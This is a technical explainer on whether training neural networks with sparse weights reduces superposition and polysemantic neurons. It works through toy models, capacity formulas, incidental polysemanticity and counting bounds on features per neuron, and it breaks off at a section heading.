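# Whether weight sparsity reduces superposition and polysemantic neurons

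## What are superposition, polysemantic neurons and weight sparsity?

Individual neurons in trained neural networks are often polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This is an obstacle for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out from a network's internals how it arrives at its outputs. The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features of its input than it has neurons, so features have to share neurons. One proposed remedy is weight sparsity, which means training the network with almost all of its connections set to zero, so that each neuron has only a few. It is still unclear whether this separates the features or leaves them sharing somewhere less visible.

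### Units, weights and features

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. A neuron in one layer multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Training sets the weights and biases, while the activations change with every input. Each weight belongs to one connection, so a weight of exactly zero is equivalent to having no connection. In ordinary, "dense" networks, nearly all weights are nonzero, and a neuron may have thousands of connections.

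Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also keep a running total for each token (a word or part of a word), in a vector called the residual stream. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes every attention head and every MLP as reading from this stream and adding its output back in. Attention heads move information between tokens, and MLPs are blocks of the neurons described above. Each coordinate of the stream is called a residual channel. "Unit" means any single coordinate of a network's activations, whether a neuron, a channel inside an attention head or a residual channel.

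A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as "inside a quoted string" or "contains a dog's snout". Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*, the starting point for most later work. They leaned towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give a neuron of its own, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. They also assumed that features correspond to directions in activation space, which has one axis for each unit. If feature *i* has direction W*ᵢ* and is present with strength x*ᵢ*, the activations are the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … over all features present. A feature whose direction lies along an axis has a unit to itself, but the formula also allows directions that don't lie along an axis.

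### Polysemantic units with and without superposition

The standard example of a polysemantic neuron comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and they found no subtle property common to all three. Language models have polysemantic neurons too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported one that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Polysemantic neurons also make the weights between them harder to interpret. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

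How common polysemantic neurons are depends on the test. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, an essay on the terminology, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of GPT-2. The explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of them, under 2%. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to re-express activations in more interpretable terms. A neuron that lacks a short description may still be useful for tracing a computation.

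Polysemanticity is observed in individual units, while superposition is a claim about the whole representation, that it holds more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. Superposition implies polysemantic units, because when there are more features than units, at least one unit must respond to more than one feature. Polysemantic units do not imply superposition, since rotating a representation with one feature per unit can make its units polysemantic without adding any features.

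Units can be polysemantic without superposition. In a layer with two units and two features, A and B, each feature might have its own unit, so that A alone gives the activations (1, 0) and B alone gives (0, 1). If the activations are rotated by 45 degrees, A gives (0.71, 0.71) and B gives (−0.71, 0.71). Both units now respond to both features, and anyone who inspected them one at a time would call them polysemantic. But the layer still has two features at right angles in two dimensions, and the next layer can undo the rotation without error. Olah (2023) sets this case aside in *Distributed Representations* as a trivial sense of "distributed", because the geometry has not changed.

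Whether anything discourages such a rotation depends on the part of the network. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis. The residual stream of an ordinary transformer has no privileged basis, so there is little point in asking what one of its channels means. Weight sparsity changes this, because rotating a matrix that is mostly zeros generally makes many of those zeros nonzero. A network with a strict limit on nonzero weights therefore cannot freely rotate its residual stream, and it makes sense to ask what a single channel means. Some of the polysemanticity that weight sparsity removes may therefore have come from rotation rather than superposition.

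Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition for reasons other than rotation. A small ReLU network can approximate the product of two numbers x and y by approximating (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and taking the difference. Its neurons respond to both x and y, although the problem has exactly two dimensions and nothing is in superposition. One could argue that x + y and x − y are the real features here, so whether these neurons count as polysemantic depends on how "feature" is defined. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also cites work arguing that polysemantic units can arise incidentally in networks with enough units to give every feature its own.

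Superposition can spread a feature across several neurons, so it does not always appear as a single neuron with two strong, distinct meanings. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Elhage and colleagues found a clearer example in a network with ten features and five hidden neurons. When each feature was present at most 4% of the time, each feature corresponded to a different pair of neurons. Five neurons make exactly ten pairs, so each neuron takes part in four features, and no neuron identifies any feature by itself.

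Sharing of this kind can lose information. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three features, red, green and blue, represented in two dimensions as arrows 120 degrees apart. A dark red (one third red, no green, no blue) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue), so no later computation can tell them apart. The ambiguity disappears if at most two of the three colours are ever present together.

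### The smallest case

Elhage and colleagues studied this trade in a toy model that squeezes a list of n feature strengths, x, into m hidden units and then tries to get the list back:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W maps the features x to the hidden units, h = Wx, and each column of W is one feature's direction. The model reconstructs the features as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where b is a bias and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ close to x, and errors on important features count for more. In the data, each feature is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

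The smallest interesting version has two features and one hidden unit. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the first feature raises the unit's value and the second lowers it. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the other, and always at full strength, there are four possible inputs.

| Input x | Hidden unit h = Wx | Wᵀh | Output x′ | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 90.25% |
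| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 4.75% |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 4.75% |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0.25% |

The −1 in the second row is interference, the error that one feature causes in the reading of another when they share units. ReLU removes this error, which would otherwise stay in the output, and the network returns exactly (1, 0). In the last row, the two features cancel inside the hidden unit, so the output is the same as for an empty input.

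So two features fit into one dimension, and the network fails on one input in 400. That figure assumes the features occur independently. If they never occurred together, the network would never fail, and if they always did, it would fail every time they appeared. A failure doesn't always erase both features: the input (1, 0.4) leaves 0.6 in the hidden unit and comes back as (0.6, 0), so the weaker feature is lost and the stronger one is understated. The alternative, W = (1, 0), keeps the first feature perfectly but misses the second whenever it occurs, which is on 5% of inputs. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* that, for a close variant of this model, superposition beats storing features at right angles when features are rare enough.

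### Sparse weights, sparse activations, sparse features

The word "sparse" has three uses in this literature, and arguments go wrong when one slides into another.

Feature sparsity means that each feature is present in few inputs. The 5% above refers to this kind of sparsity. It is a property of the data, so network design doesn't affect it. In an example from Elhage and colleagues, most tokens in a body of text do not refer to Martin Luther King. Activation sparsity means that few units are active on any one input. Weight sparsity means that most entries of the weight matrices are exactly zero, regardless of the input. It is usually measured by L0, the number of nonzero weights.

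One kind of sparsity can occur without the others. The network in the table receives sparse features, and its one unit is active on only 9.5% of inputs, but its weights are fully dense because both are nonzero. Conversely, a neuron with only two incoming connections may be active on every input. Mixture-of-experts models are often called sparse because they use only part of the network for each token, but they are weight-dense, since almost all of their weights are nonzero.

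Weight sparsity needs to be distinguished from activation sparsity, which is difficult because experiments tend to combine them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. They also imposed a milder limit on activations, with 1 in 4 nonzero, so any change in how features are distributed across units could in principle come from either constraint.

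### The larger network behind the small one

The reason to expect sparse weights to help is a conjecture that Elhage and colleagues drew from their toy model. They suggested that the networks used in practice are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". In the toy model, x stands for the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own unit, and h stands for the activations of the smaller network that actually exists. In the table, a network of one unit simulates a network of two, with occasional errors. The conjecture extends this from storing features to computing with them. Elhage and colleagues offered some support for the extension by training small networks that compute absolute values in superposition, but they also wrote that it was very unclear what to generalize from toy models to real networks.

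The imagined network in the toy model has sparse *activations*, since most features are absent most of the time. The toy model does not establish that this network would also have few *connections*, which is what weight sparsity means. That further assumption is plausible, since a detector for closing quotation marks has no evident use for most of the other things a network represents. Gao and colleagues conjecture that dense models approximate a much larger "untangled sparse network", and their programme amounts to training something like that network directly.

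Optimists expect that limiting a network's connections will separate its features. Gao and colleagues argue that a neuron that can read from or write to only a few residual channels has little room to spread a concept over many of them. If a feature lies across ten residual channels, every neuron that reads it in full needs ten weights, but if it lies on one channel, each neuron needs only one. When weights are scarce, training should favour the second arrangement. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, describes the central research bet as using many more neurons, each with a few dozen connections.

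The opposing view is that limiting connections only changes where features share units, without reducing the sharing. A limit on the number of nonzero weights penalises spreading one feature over many units, but it is much less clear that it penalises putting two features on one unit. The shared unit in the table needs only two incoming weights. Earlier work on sparse activations is also discouraging. Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent polysemantic neurons by forcing activations to be sparse, including in models where only one neuron is active at a time. In those models superposition necessarily disappeared, but the neurons remained polysemantic.

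Bricken and colleagues explain this with a small calculation. Suppose one on-off neuron helps predict the next token, and the input always contains exactly one of four equally common features, each calling for a different token. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the network predicts that feature's token with certainty and splits its probability equally among the other three tokens the rest of the time, for an average cross-entropy loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and fires for two features, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. They concluded that models trained on cross-entropy loss will generally represent more features ambiguously rather than fewer features cleanly.

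That result concerns sparse activations, so it applies to sparse weights only by analogy. But Gao and colleagues also train on cross-entropy, and the calculation does not depend on how many connections the neuron has. They report that some, but not all, of the units in one of their circuits have only one meaning across the whole range of training text.

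## Why does a network put several features on one neuron?

Polysemantic neurons have two main explanations. One is scarcity, where the network has more useful features than neurons and its loss is lower if some features share a neuron than if it leaves them out. The other is chance, where two features happen to start training on the same neuron and nothing later separates them. Both can be true of the same network, but they lead to different expectations about the effect of sparse weights.

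### Rare features share more

The two-feature network described earlier only stores and returns its input. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each of 100 features with only 40 hidden neurons. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between −1 and 1. The hidden neurons apply a ReLU, which gives the hidden layer a privileged basis.

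A ReLU neuron can compute only one side of an absolute value, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A feature that shares no neurons therefore needs two of its own, so 40 neurons can serve exactly 20 such features. Errors on feature *i* count in proportion to 0.8ⁱ, so the first 20 features carry about 98.8% of the total importance and the other 80 carry about 1.2%.

Elhage and colleagues then varied how often the features were present, and judged by eye how polysemantic each neuron was.

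| Chance that a given feature is present | Average number present at once | Hidden neurons after training |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | All monosemantic |
| 30% | 30 | Still monosemantic |
| 10% | 10 | A few slightly polysemantic |
| 3% | 3 | A small number highly polysemantic, representing unimportant features |
| 1% | 1 | More of them polysemantic |
| 0.3% | 0.3 | Polysemantic neurons represent still more features |
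| 0.1% | 0.1 | All highly polysemantic |

The trend occurs because, as features become rarer, the damage from sharing a neuron shrinks faster than the benefit. If each feature is present with probability p, representing one more feature lowers the loss on a fraction p of inputs. Most of the damage occurs when two features on the same neuron are present together, which happens on a fraction p² of inputs. In the last row of the table, only about one input in 200 contains two or more features.

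At intermediate levels, the same network contains both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons. The neurons for the most important features tend to stay monosemantic. Many others have one primary feature with a large weight and one or more secondary features with smaller weights. Nearly all of such a neuron's strongest activations come from its primary feature, while its weaker activations come from a mix of features. Elhage and colleagues point out that neurons in real language models often look like this too. Anyone who inspects only the strongest activations of such a neuron will therefore overestimate how monosemantic it is.

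They also worked out how one of these networks handles the interference. A neuron reads one feature with weight 2 and another with weight −½, and writes to their two outputs with weights ½ and 2. When the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, so the first output is correctly 1 but the second is wrongly 4. When the second feature is −1, the activation is ½, so the second output is correctly 1 and the first is wrong by only ¼. Nearly all of the interference therefore falls on the second output, and correcting it takes an extra neuron and extra connections. The extra neuron pushes that output far below zero whenever the error would arise, and the final ReLU turns the result into zero.

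### Capacity as a fraction of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, turned this trade-off into a general rule. They define the capacity of feature *i* as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the feature's direction, as before, and the sum runs over all features, including *i* itself. The numerator measures the length of the feature's own arrow, and the denominator adds its overlap with every other arrow. Capacity lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the fraction of a dimension that the feature occupies. The capacities of all the features add up to at most the number of dimensions.

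Two opposed features in one dimension, with W₁ = 1 and W₂ = −1, each have capacity 1² / (1² + (−1)²) = ½. The three colours at 120 degrees each have capacity ⅔, for a total of 2, the number of dimensions they occupy. Capacities can also be unequal. If the two opposed arrows have lengths 2 and ½, the longer one has capacity 16/17 and the shorter one 1/17.

Capacity depends only on the lengths of the arrows and the angles between them, so the two features rotated by 45 degrees in the earlier example still have capacity 1 each. A feature can therefore have a full dimension without having a neuron to itself.

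The allocation rule assumes that extra capacity for a feature never makes the loss worse, so the best network uses all the capacity it has. Suppose two features both have partial capacity, and a little more would lower the loss more for the first than for the second. Moving some capacity from the second to the first would then improve the network. At the optimum, therefore, all features with partial capacity must have the same marginal value, λ. A feature keeps a whole dimension if its marginal value is still above λ when it has one, and gets nothing if its marginal value is below λ even at zero capacity.

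Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each addition to a feature's capacity helped more than the last, the network would always do better by taking capacity from one feature to complete another, and every feature would end up with a capacity of either 0 or 1. In the toy models that Scherlis and colleagues studied, returns diminish when features are rare and increase when features are common.

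They solved one model exactly. Its target is a weighted sum of squares, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, where vᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, and its neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU. If two features share a neuron with equal weights, the neuron computes

(x₁ + x₂)² = x₁² + x₂² + 2x₁x₂

The first two terms are wanted, and the third is an error that is zero unless both features are present. How much this error matters depends on the kurtosis k of the features, which is the average of x⁴ when each feature x is standardized to mean 0 and variance 1. If a feature is present with probability p and, when present, is equally likely to be positive or negative at a fixed strength, then k = 1/p, so rare features have high kurtosis.

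In the solution, a feature gets a whole dimension if its importance is above λ and nothing if it is below 2λ/(k − 1). A feature in between shares dimensions with other features. When features are present 5% of the time, k is 20 and the sharing range runs from about 0.1λ to λ. When they are present 0.1% of the time, the range starts at about 0.002λ, so the network leaves out far fewer features. When k is 3 or less, no feature shares, and the network keeps as many of the most important features as it has dimensions.

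Suppose a layer has two neurons and four features to represent, each present 5% of the time. If the features' importances are 2, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05, the formula gives them capacities of 1, ½, ½ and 0. The most important feature gets its own dimension, the middle two share the other, and the least important is dropped. If the features were present half the time, the network would keep only the first feature and one of the middle two. A feature that is important enough gets a full dimension however rare the features are. With six features and three neurons, it is enough for a feature to be at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others.

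Scherlis and colleagues found that the same pattern predicted the behaviour of trained two-layer networks with several other activation functions. These are all toy models with independent features that the experimenters chose. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's features or their importances, so we can't calculate the best allocation and compare it with the real one.

On this explanation, a shortage of neurons leads to sharing only if the features are also rare. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) offer some evidence for this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer represents, and counted the layer as being in superposition if the estimate exceeded its number of neurons. When they compressed networks that perform algorithmic tasks, the estimate did not rise above that number. They think this is probably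 because the tasks' inputs are not sparse.

### How much a network can gain by sharing

In 2026, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner proved bounds that show how much a network can reduce its error by letting features share neurons. They consider a layer of m units that must store and return n equally important features, each present with probability p. They define the gain as how much lower the error is than that of a network that always returns zero. If the features' directions do not overlap, the best possible gain is proportional to pm, because at most m features can have their own direction.

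Without a nonlinearity, overlapping the features does not improve on this. The best gain is still proportional to pm, because nothing removes the interference. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replace the output ReLU with an odd power, t^q, which shrinks small errors much more than a strong signal. If q is at least 3 and features are rarer than about one in m^q, the best gain is proportional to pm^q. For ten units and q = 3, the gain grows as if the layer had 1,000 units. The theorem also requires more than m^q features, so that there are enough to store, and it leaves the constant factors unspecified.

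The proof does not cover ReLU, biases or features of unequal importance, although Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner expect their methods to extend to unequal importance. For features more common than one in m^q, the upper and lower bounds no longer match, so the best achievable loss is still unknown. The proof shows that good weights exist by constructing them with finite field theory, but Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner doubt that ordinary training would find anything so structured. The evidence that training takes advantage of sharing therefore comes from experiments such as the one with 100 features.

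### Sharing by accident

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for each feature to have its own. They call this incidental polysemanticity. Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, analyses the mechanism in a variant of the storage model with n features and m ≥ n hidden units. Every input contains exactly one feature, at full strength. Training adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations, which favours representing each input with few active units.

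At the start of training, each feature has a small random weight to every hidden unit. Reducing the reconstruction error makes each weight grow in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks every nonzero weight at the same constant rate. As a result, only weights above a threshold grow, and the rest shrink towards zero. The threshold rises during training, so larger and larger weights shrink to zero until each feature has only one left, usually the one that was largest at the start.

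Two features may start with their largest weights on the same unit. Any given pair does this with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there should be about n²/2m such collisions. If the two weights have the same sign, each feature produces a false reading of the other, and training pushes both weights down until at least one reaches zero. If the signs are opposite, this is the same arrangement as W = (1, −1) in the two-feature network. The output ReLU removes the error, so training does not push the features apart. Half of all collisions should have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/4m.

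The researchers tested this prediction with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 hidden units. The formula predicts 64 polysemantic neurons at 256 units and 4 at 4,096. The measured numbers followed the predicted trend, and the factor of ¼ was fairly accurate. Doubling the width only halves the number of collisions, so the expected number does not fall to one until there are 16,384 units, or 64 for every feature.

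*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025), a theoretical analysis of how sparse autoencoders train, gives a similar scale. Its proof that every feature can start with a neuron of its own assumes at least n² neurons. The proof shows that n² neurons are enough under its assumptions, but not that fewer would fail.

Incidental polysemanticity is not superposition in the sense used here, because the network has at least as many dimensions as features. Two features that share a unit have capacity ½ each, even if many other units are unused. The allocation rule of Scherlis and colleagues would not give them more, because the two features never occur together and extra capacity would not improve the reconstruction.

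That assumption is also the weakest part of the argument. A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* predicted that sharing would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features appeared independently and sometimes coincided. The reply conceded that the result was sensitive to this, but argued that most pairs of unrelated features rarely coincide. Neither side had run the experiment. *Incidental polysemanticity* also acknowledges that few networks use this kind of penalty, and that it is unclear whether the usual sources of a privileged basis, such as ReLU, would have the same effect. The published paper by Lecomte and colleagues adds neural noise as another possible cause.

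Chance cannot explain all the neuron sharing in toy models. At each level of feature sparsity, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with ten features and five neurons and kept the one with the lowest loss. When features were rare, they still shared neurons in the best networks, which is hard to attribute to an unlucky initialization. *Spectral Superposition* suggests that the days of the week might share dimensions for a different reason, because the network needs to represent their cyclic order. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in networks trained on real data.

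### What each explanation predicts for sparse weights

If scarcity is the cause, the effect of sparse weights depends on what is scarce. In the models above, neurons are scarce, and setting weights to zero does not add neurons, so a sparse network of the same width has the same reason to let features share neurons. It may even have to leave out more features, because it also has fewer connections.

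If a network instead has plenty of neurons but few connections, sharing a neuron between features helps only if it saves connections. In the absolute-value task, it does not appear to. A neuron that serves one feature needs one incoming and one outgoing weight, and a neuron that serves two features needs two of each. Pairing features therefore halves the number of neurons but leaves the number of weights unchanged, before counting any connections needed to cancel interference. By this reasoning, features should share neurons less in a wide, sparse network.

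If features share neurons by chance, sparse weights are not enough to prevent it, as the model in *Incidental polysemanticity* illustrates. Each input contains a single feature at full strength, so the hidden activations equal that feature's weights, and the penalty on activations also penalizes weights. Training leaves about one nonzero weight per feature. With 256 features and 4,096 units, roughly 256 weights out of a million are nonzero, so the network is sparser than the language models of Gao and colleagues. Yet about four of its neurons should still be polysemantic, and about 64 should be with only 256 units. More sparsity would not help, because removing any remaining weight would delete a feature without separating it from another.

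## Does a limit on connections rule out shared neurons in principle?

A limit on connections caps the number of features that can share a neuron, but the cap stays above one unless the limit is extremely tight. This cap comes from counting connections, which does not establish whether a network gains anything by sharing neurons.

### Counting connections

Suppose a layer represents n features with m neurons. Each feature arrives on its own input line and connects to d neurons, and each neuron has at most r incoming weights. Counting the connections from the features' side gives nd. Counting them from the neurons' side gives at most mr. So nd ≤ mr, or

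n/m ≤ r/d

The limit therefore rules out superposition only if r is no larger than d, that is, if a neuron has no more input lines than a feature has neurons. The two-feature network with W = (1, −1) has r = 2 and d = 1, so its single neuron holds two features, the most the bound allows.

With r = 5 and d = 2, a layer can hold 2,500 features on 1,000 neurons. Every feature has its own pair of neurons, and every neuron belongs to five pairs. A neuron in the next layer can detect a feature by adding the activations of that feature's pair and subtracting 1. If features always occur at full strength, its ReLU then outputs 1 when both neurons are active and 0 when only one is.

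A single active feature never causes an error in this scheme, because no two features have the same pair of neurons, but two active features sometimes do. Each may activate one neuron of a third feature's pair, which sets off that feature's detector. Or the two may share a neuron, whose activation of 2 is enough to set off the detectors for the other three features that use it. If each feature is drawn as a line between its two neurons, and the lines form no triangles or four-sided loops, these errors affect 50,000 of the 3.1 million possible pairs of features, or 1.6%. This is a minor drawback if features are rarely active.

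So five features can share a neuron that has only five connections, but this arrangement uses more weights. It has 5,000 incoming weights, whereas 2,500 neurons with one feature each would need only 2,500. Each detector in the next layer also needs two weights instead of one.

Gao and colleagues keep at least four nonzero weights on every neuron and attention channel during training, because neurons with too few tend to die. If those four are incoming weights and each feature uses two neurons, the bound still allows two features per neuron.

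The count also assumes that each input carries one feature. If each input carries p features, a neuron with r incoming weights can receive up to rp features, and the bound loosens to n/m ≤ rp/d. In the example above, every neuron carries five features, so a neuron in the next layer with five incoming weights can receive up to 25, and one in the layer after that up to 125. Much of this will be interference, since a neuron connected to only one member of a pair also receives the other four features that member carries. But a limit on weights does not by itself ensure that each input carries only one feature.

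When a line carries several features, the weights attached to it serve several features too. In *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025) call this circuit superposition, which they define as subnetworks sharing parameters. It does not occur in the storage model of Elhage and colleagues, where each weight belongs to one feature. Chrisman and colleagues think real networks are very unlikely to separate their weights this way, because that would limit how many circuits fit into a given set of weights. To study circuit superposition, they trained the same small architecture to output linear combinations of its inputs instead of the inputs themselves.

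### A few connections per feature are enough

Elhage and colleagues describe superposition as closely related to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. The measurements correspond to the neurons. The matrix that produces them corresponds to the incoming weights, and it can itself be sparse.

Adler and Shavit (2024) give an example of neuron sharing with few connections in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, a theoretical study of how large a network must be to compute with shared neurons. They store n on-off features in about √n log n neurons, using a random matrix of zeros and ones that connects each feature to about log n neurons. To read a feature, they average the activations of its neurons. The average is at least 1 when the feature is present. When it is absent, only the neurons it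 shares with present features contribute, and the average is at most on the order of 1/log n. If at most two features are present at once, a threshold of ½ identifies exactly which ones are present, with high probability over the choice of matrix.

The proof doesn't specify the constant factors. If they are 1 and the logarithms are natural, 10,000 features need about 921 neurons. Each feature connects to about nine neurons, and each neuron takes input from about 100 features. If an absent feature shares one of its nine neurons with a feature that is present, its reading is about 0.11, well below the threshold. The ratio r/d is about 100/9.2, or 10.9, which equals the number of features per neuron, so the code has as many features per neuron as the counting bound allows.

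In this matrix, 99% of the weights are zero, but the remaining 1% still connects each neuron to about 100 of its 10,000 input lines, and each neuron therefore responds to about 100 features. The bound depends on the number of connections left on each neuron, so the percentage of zeros is a poor guide to whether neurons are shared.

### What it costs to spread a feature

There is reason to expect sparse weights to make shared neurons less common, though not to rule them out, because a feature spread over more channels takes more weights to read. If k neurons each read one of k features, they need k weights in total when every feature has its own channel, but k² when the features are rotated together across all k channels.

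This argument applies only where the network uses the features individually. A layer that just copies k channels to k other channels needs k weights whether or not the features are rotated, because it can copy the mixtures without separating the features.

Superposition that spreads each feature over several neurons also requires many connections. To move a feature from d neurons to d others, a single layer must connect each old neuron to each new one, which takes d² connections. In Adler and Shavit's code, d is about nine, and moving a feature takes about 85 connections instead of the one it would otherwise need.

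Scarce weights therefore push d down towards 1. But lowering d raises the cap r/d, so the pressure that aligns features with neurons also leaves more room, in theory, for several features to share a neuron. This sharing is limited because features that share their only neuron cannot be told apart by their pattern across neurons. Two features can use opposite signs, as in the two-feature network, but with more than two, later layers need other information, such as the context, to distinguish the features.

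Elhage and colleagues define basis alignment and superposition as separate properties. A representation is basis-aligned if every feature's direction lies along a single axis, and it is in superposition if the matrix WᵀW has no inverse, which is always the case when there are more features than units. The matrix W = (1, −1), which represents two features in opposite directions on one unit, has both properties. Gao and colleagues also leave open the possibility of superposition in their own networks. They suggest that a small amount of superposition across groups of a few units may be fundamentally advantageous, although they think much wider networks might remove it.

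### How many neurons does computation need?

Neurons can store many more features than they can compute with. In theory, m neurons can store a number of features that grows exponentially with m. Adler and Shavit proved that, for a broad class of tasks, m neurons can compute only on the order of m²/log m features. For 1,000 neurons, that is about 100,000 features, up to a constant factor.

One of their tasks is to compute n logical ANDs, each true when two particular input features are both present. Another is to permute n features, which means outputting them in a different order. For both tasks, they give lower bounds on the order of √(n log n) neurons and n log n parameters.

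The proof is a counting argument. Suppose one network design must be able to compute any of F different functions, depending on its parameters. Each function needs its own parameter setting, so for almost all of the functions, describing the parameters takes at least log₂F bits. Counting each ordering of n outputs as a different function gives F = n!, and log₂(n!) grows in proportion to n log n. The bound keeps this form even if the network is wrong on a fixed fraction of inputs, provided that fraction is below one half. To convert bits to neurons, Adler and Shavit assume that each parameter takes a constant number of bits and that the weight matrices are square, so a layer of m neurons has about m² parameters.

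For n = 10,000, with logarithms to base 2 and constants ignored, the bounds come to about 365 neurons and 133,000 parameters. A 365 by 365 matrix has about 133,000 entries, so a network of the minimum width would need nearly all its weights.

This seems to show that features cannot share neurons in a sparse network. If the task needs 133,000 weights and each neuron has only ten, the network needs 13,300 neurons, which is more than the number of features. By this reasoning, a strict enough limit on connections would make superposition unnecessary.

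### Bits are not weights

The inference fails because the proof bounds the number of bits, although the abstract states the result in parameters. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a related toy model, also describes it as a bound on the bits of parameters. The number of bits is proportional to the number of parameters in a dense matrix with fixed bits per weight, but not in a sparse matrix, where the positions of the nonzero weights also carry information. Gao and colleagues estimate that specifying which L0 weights out of N are nonzero takes about L0 log N bits.

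Permutation illustrates the difference. To reorder 10,000 features, a network can give each one its own neuron with a single incoming weight of 1. That takes 10,000 weights, far fewer than 133,000. Specifying the order takes at least log₂(10,000!), or about 118,500 bits, and the positions of the weights supply all of them, since choosing one of 10,000 inputs takes about 13.3 bits. A neuron can compute an AND as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) with two incoming weights and a bias, so 10,000 ANDs take 20,000 weights.

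The same calculation can be done for a layer with 1,300 inputs and 1,300 neurons, where every neuron has ten incoming weights. Specifying a neuron's ten inputs takes about 82 bits, and the signs of their weights take another ten. The whole layer then holds about 119,000 bits, just enough to specify any permutation of 10,000 features. So the information bound does not rule out nearly eight features per neuron, even with only ten connections each, and with more precise weights it would require even fewer neurons.

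In general, a layer of m neurons with r weights each can be described in roughly mr log m bits, and n features need about n log n bits. If the two logarithms are similar, n/m can be at most about r. This is the earlier counting bound with d = 1, derived differently. Both bounds show only that the limit on connections does not by itself rule out such a network, not that one exists.

As in the absolute-value task, sharing neurons saves no weights in a permutation when every input and output has its own line, because each input needs at least one nonzero weight whether or not it shares neurons. Sharing neurons could save weights only if inputs already share lines, and the simple counting bound again does not cover that case.

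### Trading weights for neurons

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to their lower bound on neurons, using about √n log n neurons and n log² n parameters. For permutation, they begin with a wide network that reads each feature from the shared neurons into its own coordinate, reorders the coordinates, and spreads the features over shared neurons again. They then multiply the matrices together in advance, so the network that runs has no wide middle stage.

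For 10,000 features, with natural logarithms and the constants set to 1 as before, the options compare as follows.

| How the network permutes 10,000 features | Width of its widest layer | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|
| Every feature has its own neuron throughout | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Features share neurons at the input and output but not in between | 10,000 | About 184,000 |
| Features share neurons throughout | 921 | About 536,000 |

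The two matrices in the middle row are 99% zeros, but their product is mostly nonzero. Each feature links about nine input neurons to about nine output neurons, for a total of about 848,000 links. These fall on about 536,000 different weights, or 63% of the matrix, so many weights are part of more than one feature's links. This is the circuit superposition that Chrisman and colleagues describe.

Sharing neurons throughout makes the network about eleven times narrower but uses more than 50 times as many weights. The true constants would change these figures, and the proof requires a somewhat wider network to limit noise. Even so, superposition in these constructions clearly requires fewer neurons but more weights, which supports the expectation that features will share neurons less in a wide, sparse network.

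These results cover on-off features and inputs with few features present. The construction assumes that at most two are present at a time, and the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially with that limit. The lower bound applies to a design that must be able to compute any function in a large family, but a single function may have a much shorter description.

### When sharing does save weights

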